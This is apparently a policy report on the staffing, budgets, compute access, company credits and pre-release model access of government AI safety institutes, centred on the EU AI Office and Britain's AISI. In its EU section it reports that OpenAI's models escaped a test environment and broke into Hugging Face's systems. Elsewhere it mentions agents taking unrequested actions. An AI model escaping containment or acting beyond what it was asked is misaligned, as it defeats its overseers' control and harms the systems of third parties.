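The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only about 40 work in its AI safety unit. The EU budget spreads the office's staff costs over several lines. Most other institutes outside Britain and the United States are smaller, and some consist largely of people already on the payroll of existing agencies. For these bodies, staff numbers are often more informative than budgets.

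### The EU AI Office's staff

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024. According to the OECD's database of AI policies, the office enforces the AI Act and also represents the Commission in international AI forums. In May 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have 140 staff in five units, according to Eunews (2024). One unit would identify and test for the risks of very capable models, and another would promote uses of AI such as weather modeling and cancer diagnosis, so not all 140 staff would work on safety.

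The office took about two years to reach that size. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, about 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people working on the rules within a year. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It seems to have missed that target, because several months later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that it had "more than 140".

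According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen also replied that the model safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026) gives a figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The difference could come from departures or from counting posts instead of people, and it matters little for comparisons with other institutes.

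A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units together had 71 staff in mid-2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. This implies that the compliance unit had about 30 to 35. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across both units during 2027.

| Date | Whole office | Staff on the AI Act or model safety |
|---|---|---|
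| May 2024 | 140 (plan) | No figure |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure |
| End of 2025 | 160 (plan) | No figure |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | 71 in the two units, including 36 to just over 40 on safety |
| 2027 | No figure | About 111 in the two units (plan) |

Enforcement staff grew from about a third of the office at the end of 2024 to about half by mid-2026, if Voss's 30 people did roughly the same jobs as the two units do now.

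### Pay, nationality and vacancies

Transformer found recent job postings offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, and the salaries compare well with academic pay, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer specialists more.

Recruits must also be citizens of an EU country. A staffing consultant told Transformer that the office probably had no formal rule on balancing the 27 nationalities but faced political pressure to do so. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It reported around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. At least two people left the EU office for AISI that year.

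Despite low pay, the safety unit hired researchers from the University of Oxford, Google and AISI, and the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

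The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but had not chosen anyone by May 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The office therefore spent its first year and a half, including the months when the rules for general-purpose models first applied, building a testing team without the two people meant to lead the technical work.

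### Why the office's budget is hard to find

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. An EU agency, by contrast, has its own budget and publishes its own accounts. In a presentation to national governments, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that the office's new powers did not require it to become an agency. The office's costs will therefore stay mixed with the department's.

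Even a complete budget for the EU AI Office would be a poor measure of safety spending, because much of it would pay for promoting AI. The European Commission's page about the office lists six units, including units for robotics, health and AI for societal good.

The best-known figure for the EU AI Office's funding is the €46.5 million that Araujo and colleagues listed as setup funding. Transformer gives the same sum, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Neither source gives the period the money covers, so it can't be converted into an annual budget.

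The estimated costs of a recent expansion of the office's duties show most clearly how the EU pays for it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. One amendment would make the office responsible for AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that this would take the equivalent of 53 full-time staff: 5 permanent officials, 43 people on temporary contracts and 5 experts on loan from national governments. It expected the following costs.

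| Item (€ millions) | Main source in the EU budget | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract staff and national experts | Digital Europe program, support spending | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Permanent officials | Commission administration | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Other administrative costs | Digital Europe program, support spending | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Operations | Digital Europe program, AI | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 4.11 | 7.75 |

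Most of the people who would enforce the new rules are paid from Digital Europe, the EU's funding program for digital technology, which supports the development and spread of AI. The Commission's administrative budget covers only the 5 officials, not the other 48 people.

Little of this is new money. The Commission planned to move 15 existing staff into the new jobs, leaving 38 posts to fill, and to take the 2027 support money from Digital Europe's AI budget line. It may also have spent less than planned in 2026. The estimate assumed that the contract staff would work for half of that year, but Politis reports that the posts will become available in 2027.

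In the estimate, each contract employee or national expert costs about €101,000 a year and each official €188,000. At those rates, a safety unit of 40 people would cost roughly €4.0 million to €7.5 million a year, depending on the mix, and all 140 staff would cost €14 million to €26 million. If the €46.5 million was meant to cover salaries, it would have paid for a fully staffed office for about two to three years.

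### Contracts for model evaluation

The office also pays outside organizations to help it test models. In 2025 it offered contracts worth up to €9.08 million, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an employee of a procurement firm, gives the value of each of the six parts, called lots. FAR.AI leads the work on the first lot, which will take three years. The last column assumes that the other lots will take three years too.

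| Lot | Tender value | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80m | €0.60m |
| Cyberattacks | €2.00m | €0.67m |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | €0.60m |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | €0.40m |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and discrimination | €1.20m | €0.40m |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | €0.36m |
| Total | €9.08m | €3.03m |

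These are the values in the tender, and the signed contracts may be worth less.

The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, lists similar tasks for each of the first five contractors. They hold workshops with the office to describe how a model could cause harm and to set thresholds for when a risk becomes serious. They then build new tests that only the Commission may use and fit existing public tests into the same framework. Private tests are valuable because developers cannot train models on the questions. The contractors must also brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. At the office's request, they will run more complex studies, such as attempts to defeat a model's safeguards or measurements of how much a model helps someone carry out a dangerous task.

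*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads a consortium on the first lot with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modeling, weapons and test development. FAR.AI will also try to defeat models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, won work on sociotechnical risks.

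The contracts bring in specialists whom the office would struggle to hire, and who need not move to Brussels or be EU citizens. But the sums are small. Six organizations share the first lot, which costs €0.6 million a year, about as much as six of the Commission's contract employees.

The contracts add noticeably to the EU's narrow safety spending. Without the sociotechnical lot, which is closer to broad safety work, they come to about €2.6 million a year. Adding the estimated cost of the safety unit gives a total of €7–10 million ($8–12 million at the exchange rate Transformer used). That is close to CAISSI's $10 million and about a tenth of AISI's budget. The estimate leaves out computing, senior managers and shared Commission services, so the true cost is probably somewhat higher.

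### More powers than people

On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and interview a company's staff during an investigation. Citizens, businesses and whistleblowers have new channels for complaints, which staff must read. Even before these powers took effect, Transformer put the number of the office's responsibilities at well over 100.

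The office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Sending a request takes little work, but checking the answer may require staff who can reproduce a company's tests or find what the company left out.

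By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI. With 71 staff in the two units, the office has fewer than three people per signatory, or about one and a half counting only the safety unit. The ratio is crude because the most demanding rules apply only to the most capable models, and the office must also supervise some companies that have not signed. Still, it suggests that the office can examine a few companies closely but not all of them at once.

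The 38 additional staff reported just before enforcement began are better read as planned posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as people who would begin monitoring AI companies, and was one of several reports that gave the impression the new staff had already arrived. The Commission had requested exactly 38 extra posts for supervising AI products, and it was still advertising jobs in the two units that week. The posts also come with new duties, so they will relieve existing staff less than 38 extra people with no new duties would.

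Other experts help the office without appearing in its headcount. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists held its first meeting shortly before August 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the department's cyber unit, and Anthropic had offered that agency access to its Mythos model. National authorities supervise most other AI products. The Commission estimated that these authorities would have needed 117 full-time staff in total to do the product supervision that the office expected to do with 53. Centralizing the work could avoid much duplication, but the gap may also mean that the estimate of 53 was too low.

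A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Eight think tanks made the same demand in an open letter, as AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported in September. If the Commission fills the posts planned for 2027, the two units will have about 111 people, or 69% of the recommended 160, but some of them will supervise products.

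The EU AI Office is limited by law as well as by staff and budget. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It was unclear whether the office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes *New York Times* reporting that describes this legal gap alongside the limits on staff and budget. Commissioners had also not decided whether they wanted stricter regulation, given the possible economic cost. A larger safety unit could have investigated the incident faster, but the same exemption would have applied.

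### South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia

Four other governments have an institute with its own money or staff, although none of the four is an independent legal body.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 as a new unit within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. The institute depends on the laboratory for its administration. A national AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives the institute a legal basis. The government planned to have about 30 staff in place during 2025. As with NIST, the institute's budget can't be inferred from its parent body's total budget.

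In May 2024 Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Two public bodies had put S$50 million into the center in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. If that money covers five years, it comes to S$10 million a year. It was not part of the surge of 2023, because it predates it and was also for work on privacy and other kinds of digital trust.

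Araujo and colleagues listed C$50 million for Canada's institute without giving a period. The money was for five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The federal government announced it as new money in its 2024 budget and launched the institute within its industry department that November. Part of the money passes through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council, a public laboratory, so the institute can have few staff of its own even when it uses its full budget.

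Australia followed late, announcing in November 2025 that an institute would open within its Department of Industry, Science and Resources in early 2026. The government soon committed A$29.9 million. If that is spread over four years, as is normal in Australian budgets, the institute would receive about A$7.5 million a year, all of it new funding.

### Japan and India

Japan's institute mainly coordinates the work of about a dozen ministries and agencies and several national research institutes. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Some of its staff are on loan from other organizations, and its funding so far has combined new money for the agency with salaries that other bodies were already paying. In December 2025, when the institute had roughly 30 staff, the government said it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually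 reach about 200, close to the size of Britain's AISI. That growth would make it more like the British institute than a coordinating office, and would require a larger budget.

India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national program that mostly pays for computing power, startups and training. The institute has a central hub and relies on universities and other partners for the research. In March 2024, the cabinet had approved ₹103.7 billion for the five-year mission, including only ₹205 million (0.2%) for its "Safe and Trusted AI" part, or about ₹41 million (roughly $0.5 million) a year. That sum predates the institute and also covers projects on bias and privacy, so it is broad safety spending and an upper limit on the institute's share of the mission's original budget. The government may have added money since.

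### France and China

In January 2025, France announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without creating a new legal body. INESIA connects four existing organizations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government team that analyzes digital platforms. The prime minister's office for defense and national security steers the network with the economy ministry. The government gave no separate budget or staff number at the launch, and the people doing the tests remain employees of the four members.

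China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It links universities, state research institutes and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association announced neither a budget nor a staff of its own. Its members do substantial research on AI safety, but they would probably have done much of it without the association, and we cannot infer from the association's existence how much the Chinese government spends on that research.

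### Three models and their hidden costs

These arrangements follow three models. A funded institute, such as AISI, hires its own people. A coordinating office, such as Japan's, has a small core and draws on other agencies. In a network such as INESIA, the members keep their own money and staff.

Budget comparisons make coordinating offices and networks look smaller than they are. If each of INESIA's four members assigned ten people to testing AI models, at the €101,000 a year the Commission expects to pay for a contract employee, the work would cost about €4 million a year. That is roughly the lower estimate for the EU's safety unit, yet INESIA's own budget could still be zero. The members may also provide laboratories, computers and security-cleared offices that a new institute would have to buy.

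Adding up the members' full budgets would be a worse mistake, because it would greatly overstate spending on AI safety. France's cybersecurity agency, for example, employs hundreds of people, nearly all of whom protect ordinary computer systems. A fairer measure would be the number of full-time staff who work on AI safety, including people on loan, multiplied by their average cost, but few governments publish that number.

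A network can start quickly and use experts whom a new institute could not hire. But its members can recall their staff when a cyberattack or a budget cut makes other work more urgent. A dedicated budget at least makes it possible to see when a government reduces its effort.

Reassigned staff leave other work undone, so a comparison of countries' safety work should include them, but not as new money.

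In the table below, "official" means a government or the EU gave the figure or the total it is calculated from. "Reported" means the figure comes from press or other outside accounts, and "unavailable" means there is no usable figure for the institute itself. Most national budgets are launch figures, which later decisions may have changed. Dollar amounts use approximate exchange rates for the year of the announcement, except for the EU.

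| Institute | Model | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Funded body within the Commission | Unavailable; €7m–€10m ($8m–$12m) estimated for narrow safety | More than 140, including over 40 on safety (official) |
| South Korea | Funded institute within a public laboratory | Unavailable | About 30 planned for 2025 (reported) |
| Singapore | Funded institute at a university | S$10m ($7.5m) if over five years (official total) | Unavailable |
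| Canada | Funded institute within a ministry | C$10m ($7m) (official) | Unavailable |
| Australia | Funded institute within a ministry | A$7.5m ($5m) if over four years (official total) | Unavailable |
| Japan | Coordinating office | Unavailable | About 30 in December 2025 (reported) |
| India | Coordinating office with research partners | At most ₹41m ($0.5m) in the original plan (official) | Unavailable |
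| France | Network | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| China | Network | Unavailable | Unavailable |

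## Computing power, model access and staff given to the institutes

Institutes receive several resources outside their budgets, including staff on loan. Some governments let their institutes use public supercomputers, and AI companies provide technical help and early access to models. An institute may need these resources more than extra cash, but most have no reliable price, and the values that governments and companies announce for them can be many times too high.

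### Time on public supercomputers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities among its resources. The facilities are part of the AI Research Resource and the government's program for a much larger, "exascale" supercomputer. The sum is nearly 23 times AISI's annual budget of £66 million, but it is the cost of machines that AISI shares with many other users.

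The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts investment in the two original clusters, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, at about £350 million by 2030. The government has committed another £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by the same year. AISI does not break down its £1.5 billion figure, but that total is hard to reach without counting much of the expansion or the exascale machine, so part of it is probably for computers that are not yet available.

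Isambard-AI has 5,444 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Running continuously, they would supply about 47.7 million chip-hours a year. The *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals from the national research funding agency, UKRI, offers outside projects 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours each. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The largest of these allocations is about 3% of the machine's yearly capacity.

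AISI does not state on its website how many hours it uses, so any estimate of their value depends on assumptions. Suppose AISI uses 5% of Isambard-AI, or about 2.4 million chip-hours a year. At an assumed rental price of £2 an hour, a cloud company would charge about £4.8 million. The cost to the government may be lower. If the £350 million covers seven years of both clusters, 5% of them costs £2.5 million a year. Either amount would be a useful addition to AISI's budget, but both are less than half a percent of £1.5 billion.

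Priority also helps because a team testing a model shortly before its release cannot wait months for a turn. The UK government promised it to AISI's predecessor in 2023, before either machine was running. But public supercomputers are of limited help in testing the most advanced commercial models, because developers normally keep these on servers they control and let testers use them over a network. Anyone given a copy could leak it or have it stolen. AISI needs the public machines mainly for its own experiments and for models that anyone can download.

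### Company pledges to the AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest recent pledges of company resources went to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI. Alongside the government's £100 million in cash, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million between them. The Cabinet Office lists different terms for each company, and two more companies offered help without putting a value on it:

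| Company | What it offers | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense program | £100m |
| Anthropic | Model credits, model access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100m |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly access to its Gemini and science models | None |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI-biology models, and technical expertise | None |

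OpenAI's £100 million appears to cover only the credits, and model access is extra. Anthropic's figure is a maximum that includes credits, access and staff time, so Anthropic could give far fewer credits than OpenAI and still keep its promise. OpenAI's offer is also more flexible, because the lab could use computing credits to run its own software, whereas Anthropic's model credits pay only for the use of Anthropic's models.

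None of the companies' share is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The lab will have to pay its scientists and buy its equipment with the government's £100 million and whatever philanthropists add. The Cabinet Office gives no expiry date for the credits and does not explain how the companies priced them.

Nvidia made a similar pledge that month, promising computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, or about £38 million, that is more than half of AISI's budget. But most of it is for the wider research community rather than AISI. The Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) names the other recipients as Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. British cloud companies will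 supply the computing, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet settled which companies or the terms.

Some of Nvidia's support could also go to general AI research. The Oxford-led laboratory develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt, and the one led by University College London works on new open-source designs. Nvidia says the computing is for safety and security, but whether to count it that way should depend on the projects that eventually use it.

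### What £100 million of credits might cost

Companies normally value donated credits at the price they charge customers. That price has to cover the electricity and hardware needed to answer each additional question, but it also helps pay for model training, research and sales staff, most of which the company would pay for anyway. Donated credits therefore usually cost the company less than their face value, and those the recipient never uses cost it almost nothing.

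The table below shows what £100 million of credits would cost the giver under different assumptions. Neither the cost ratios nor the shares of credits used come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Share of credits used | Cost is 20% of price | Cost is 40% of price | Cost is 60% of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £20m | £40m | £60m |
| 70% | £14m | £28m | £42m |
| 40% | £8m | £16m | £24m |

Under the middle assumptions, credits cost the company 40% of their face value and 70% of them are used, so a £100 million pledge costs it £28 million. On the same assumptions, the whole £200 million for the lab would cost the companies £56 million. Their nominal contribution is twice the government's, but on this estimate their actual cost would be a little over half of the government's. The calculation is rough, partly because Anthropic's share includes staff time.

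A cost ratio of 20% to 60% could be too low if a company's servers are already full, because each free request then displaces one that a customer would have paid for, and the company loses nearly the full price. If the company has spare capacity, the extra cost could be lower than the table shows.

The credits' value to the recipient has to be estimated separately. Suppose the lab uses £70 million of credits, but with £100 million in cash it would have bought only £30 million of model use and spent the rest on scientists and equipment. The credits save it £30 million. The other £40 million of use may still help, but the lab would not have chosen to pay for it. The credits are therefore worth between £30 million and £70 million to the lab, which could exceed the £28 million they cost the company. Credits can be a sensible gift even when the headline figure overstates their value.

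The value of the credits can also change. If the price of using a model halves during the lab's first few years, the same credits will buy twice as much use, but a cheaper model from a rival could make them less useful. The company that donates the credits may also gain a customer, since scientists who build their software around its models may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

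### Model access before release

A typical access agreement lets an institute test a model before the public can use it. The institute's staff try to find out, for example, how much the model can help with a cyberattack and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. They report the results to the developer, which can then fix problems before release.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the knowledge to comply. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

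The center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

AISI has tested Google DeepMind's models since November 2023. The two expanded their cooperation in December 2025, when the company promised AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The promise is in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind describe joint research on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's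 economic effects, in which the company shares data and ideas as well as models.

This access has no market price, because companies do not sell early, unrestricted versions of their best models to outside testers. Replacement cost is not a useful measure of its value either, because AISI could not afford to train a comparable model, and testing its own model would reveal little about the flaws in Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

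The cost to the company is also a poor guide to how much the public benefits from access. Giving testers access takes some computing and staff time, and risks leaks or a delayed release. The public benefit depends on what the testers find, which may be nothing or may be a flaw that would have helped criminals attack hospitals.

In 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI could not have produced the findings that quickly without early access, however large its budget.

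A few months later, AISI lost some of that access while its budget stayed the same. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in early September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

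An American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The White House had dropped its request for a US review before the British tests by October 11 (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI's budget is £66 million a year, so the British government would have spent £5.5 million on the institute during about a month without full access. The institute could still do research and test older models, but the money could not have bought early access to the new ones.

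Recording access directly is better than converting it into pounds. An institute could publish how many models it tested before release, how many days it had with each, and whether it received a version without safeguards. It could also report its supercomputer use in chip-hours rather than pounds.

### Borrowed staff and technical help

Staff are easier to value because they have salaries. Japan's institute and the EU AI Office both use people on loan from other public bodies. CAISI gets help from evaluators across the US government, who take part in its tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. If ten of these evaluators each spent a quarter of their time on the center's work, at the $203,000 a year that NIST expects a new employee to cost, their help would be worth about $0.5 million, or 5% of a $10 million budget.

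Institutes can also exchange staff. The British and American institutes agreed to do so in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. An exchange helps both institutes learn each other's methods, but neither gains staff overall if they send the same number of people.

Help from companies' staff is harder to count. Anthropic's offer to the AI Biosecurity Lab includes technical support, and AISI's research with Google DeepMind takes up the time of the company's scientists. Neither the memorandum with Google DeepMind nor NIST's announcement mentions company employees working inside an institute. AISI pays the people it has hired from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they are not an in-kind resource.

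### Does access make the institutes dependent?

An institute that relies on companies for access to their models has reason to avoid offending them. A company can decide which version of a model to provide and how long the testers have it, and under a voluntary agreement it can end access altogether. Even if the company makes no threat, staff may soften a public report because they expect to lose access to the next model if it is harsh.

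Governments can also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. The memorandum that promised AISI priority access also covered a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The department responsible for AISI was therefore discussing access with a company that hoped to supply the government. The memorandum says that taking part will not affect Google's chances when it competes for contracts. This addresses favoritism in purchasing but not the pressure to keep a partner happy.

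The events of September 2026 confirm that AISI's access was fragile, but they are weak evidence that companies use access to influence findings. The request came from the White House, and nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an unwelcome result. AISI also publishes findings that embarrass developers. Stan (2026) noted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that AISI's testers have caught AI agents taking actions nobody asked them to take. But self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside, because a softened report looks much like a report on a safer model.

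Defenders of the agreements reply that an institute without access to a model cannot test it, however independent the institute is. Outsiders can examine a model after its release, but only with the safeguards on, and by then it may already have begun to cause damage. They can examine Mythos 5.1 only if they belong to an organization allowed to use it.

This reply is right that the institutes need access, but it does not show that the access has to be voluntary. Companies also benefit from the tests, which gives governments some bargaining power. They learn about flaws from specialists with security clearance, and can cite an outside evaluation when they release a model. An institute that has agreements with several developers also depends less on any one of them. However, all five of CAISI's partners are American or have American owners, so a single request from Washington could affect AISI's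 access to all of them.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. He warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" should not assume such arrangements are permanent.

### Terms that would reduce the dependence

A legal right of access would help most, because companies could no longer withdraw access at will. To replace what AISI gets voluntarily, a law would have to cover models before release, require companies to provide versions without safeguards, and guarantee enough time to test them. The EU AI Office's powers do not go that far, because testing before release is exempt.

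Such a law would work less well if a foreign government made conflicting demands. If Britain had required pre-release testing in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced contradictory demands from the British and American governments. They might have complied with the White House and delayed their British releases. A model offered only to American organizations might not have been covered by the law at all.

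Publication rights would address the risk of softened findings. An agreement could give the developer a fixed period to fix flaws, then let the institute publish all its results except details that would help an attacker. Google DeepMind and AISI plan joint publications, but their published memorandum does not give AISI the right to publish over the company's objection.

A right to publish CAISI's findings would need to bind the US government too, because critics fear that the White House could suppress them. The administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to provide.

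Public computing can replace computing credits from companies, but not access to closed models. With enough time on Isambard-AI, AISI can study downloadable models, develop new tests and check results without a developer's help. A secure public facility could also run a closed model under the institute's control, but the developer would have to hand over a copy, and few companies would do that unless a law required it.

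## Public research grants for AI safety

Besides running their own institutes, governments pay universities, non-profits and companies to study AI safety. The best-documented programs are British, and the four largest have a combined headline value of £99.5 million. That sum includes money from companies and charities, money that officials may never have awarded, and a program that has since turned to cybersecurity.

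### AISI's first two programs

AISI's first program, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, focused more on the institutions and infrastructure that use AI than on the models. Ministers announced £8.5 million for it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Each project could receive up to £200,000 over 12 months from February 2025.

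The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the 20 grant winners. One team examined the safety of AI agents that operate a computer, and another looked at how AI-made disinformation could worsen public disorder after a security incident. Others studied AI in hospitals, courts and driverless vehicles, or the training of union workers. Most of this spending is on AI safety in the broad sense.

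Twenty grants of up to £200,000 each cost at most £4 million, which left at least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million. The UK government had planned to invite larger bids later (*Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*). But in mid-2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed no second phase, only a newer program, the Challenge Fund. The institute may have moved the leftover money there. If so, adding the two programs' headline figures counts about £4.5 million twice.

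The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on topics such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI and human oversight of autonomous systems. The fund received more than a hundred applications in its first three months, AISI reported in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. AISI had planned to pay researchers only when a project ended, which would have been hard on small organizations, but switched to monthly payments in arrears.

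The UK government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The fund closed on August 1, 2025, and its entry in the government's procurement database was still marked "closed" when officials last edited it in late October (Contracts Finder, 2025). AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners, so it is unclear how much of the £5 million it awarded.

### The Alignment Project

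The AI Security Institute's (AISI) largest grant program is the Alignment Project, which it runs with more than a dozen partners. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, its funding had reached £27 million and AISI had announced the first 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

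Three grant-funded projects are examples of narrow safety research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including whether making a system forget things could help people control it. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

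The funders fall into three groups:

| Group | Members | Form of support | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and CIFAR | AISI, UKRI and ARIA in Britain; the Canadian institute with CIFAR; the Australian institute | Grants; details mostly unpublished | C$1m (about £0.5m) from CIFAR |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic | Cash from OpenAI; computing from AWS and Anthropic; Microsoft's unspecified | £5.6m from OpenAI; up to £5m in AWS credits |
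| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Grants, investment and administration | None |

Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million from the £27 million leaves about £21.4 million, the most that governments could have contributed. If the £27 million also includes £5 million of AWS credits, that maximum is £16.4 million. The public share must be lower still, because other companies and philanthropies also gave money.

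It is unclear whether the £15 million total includes the credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the credits separately from grants but gives no sum for the grants alone. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals", which sounds like cash. But Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes the same £15 million as paying for grants, computing and venture capital.

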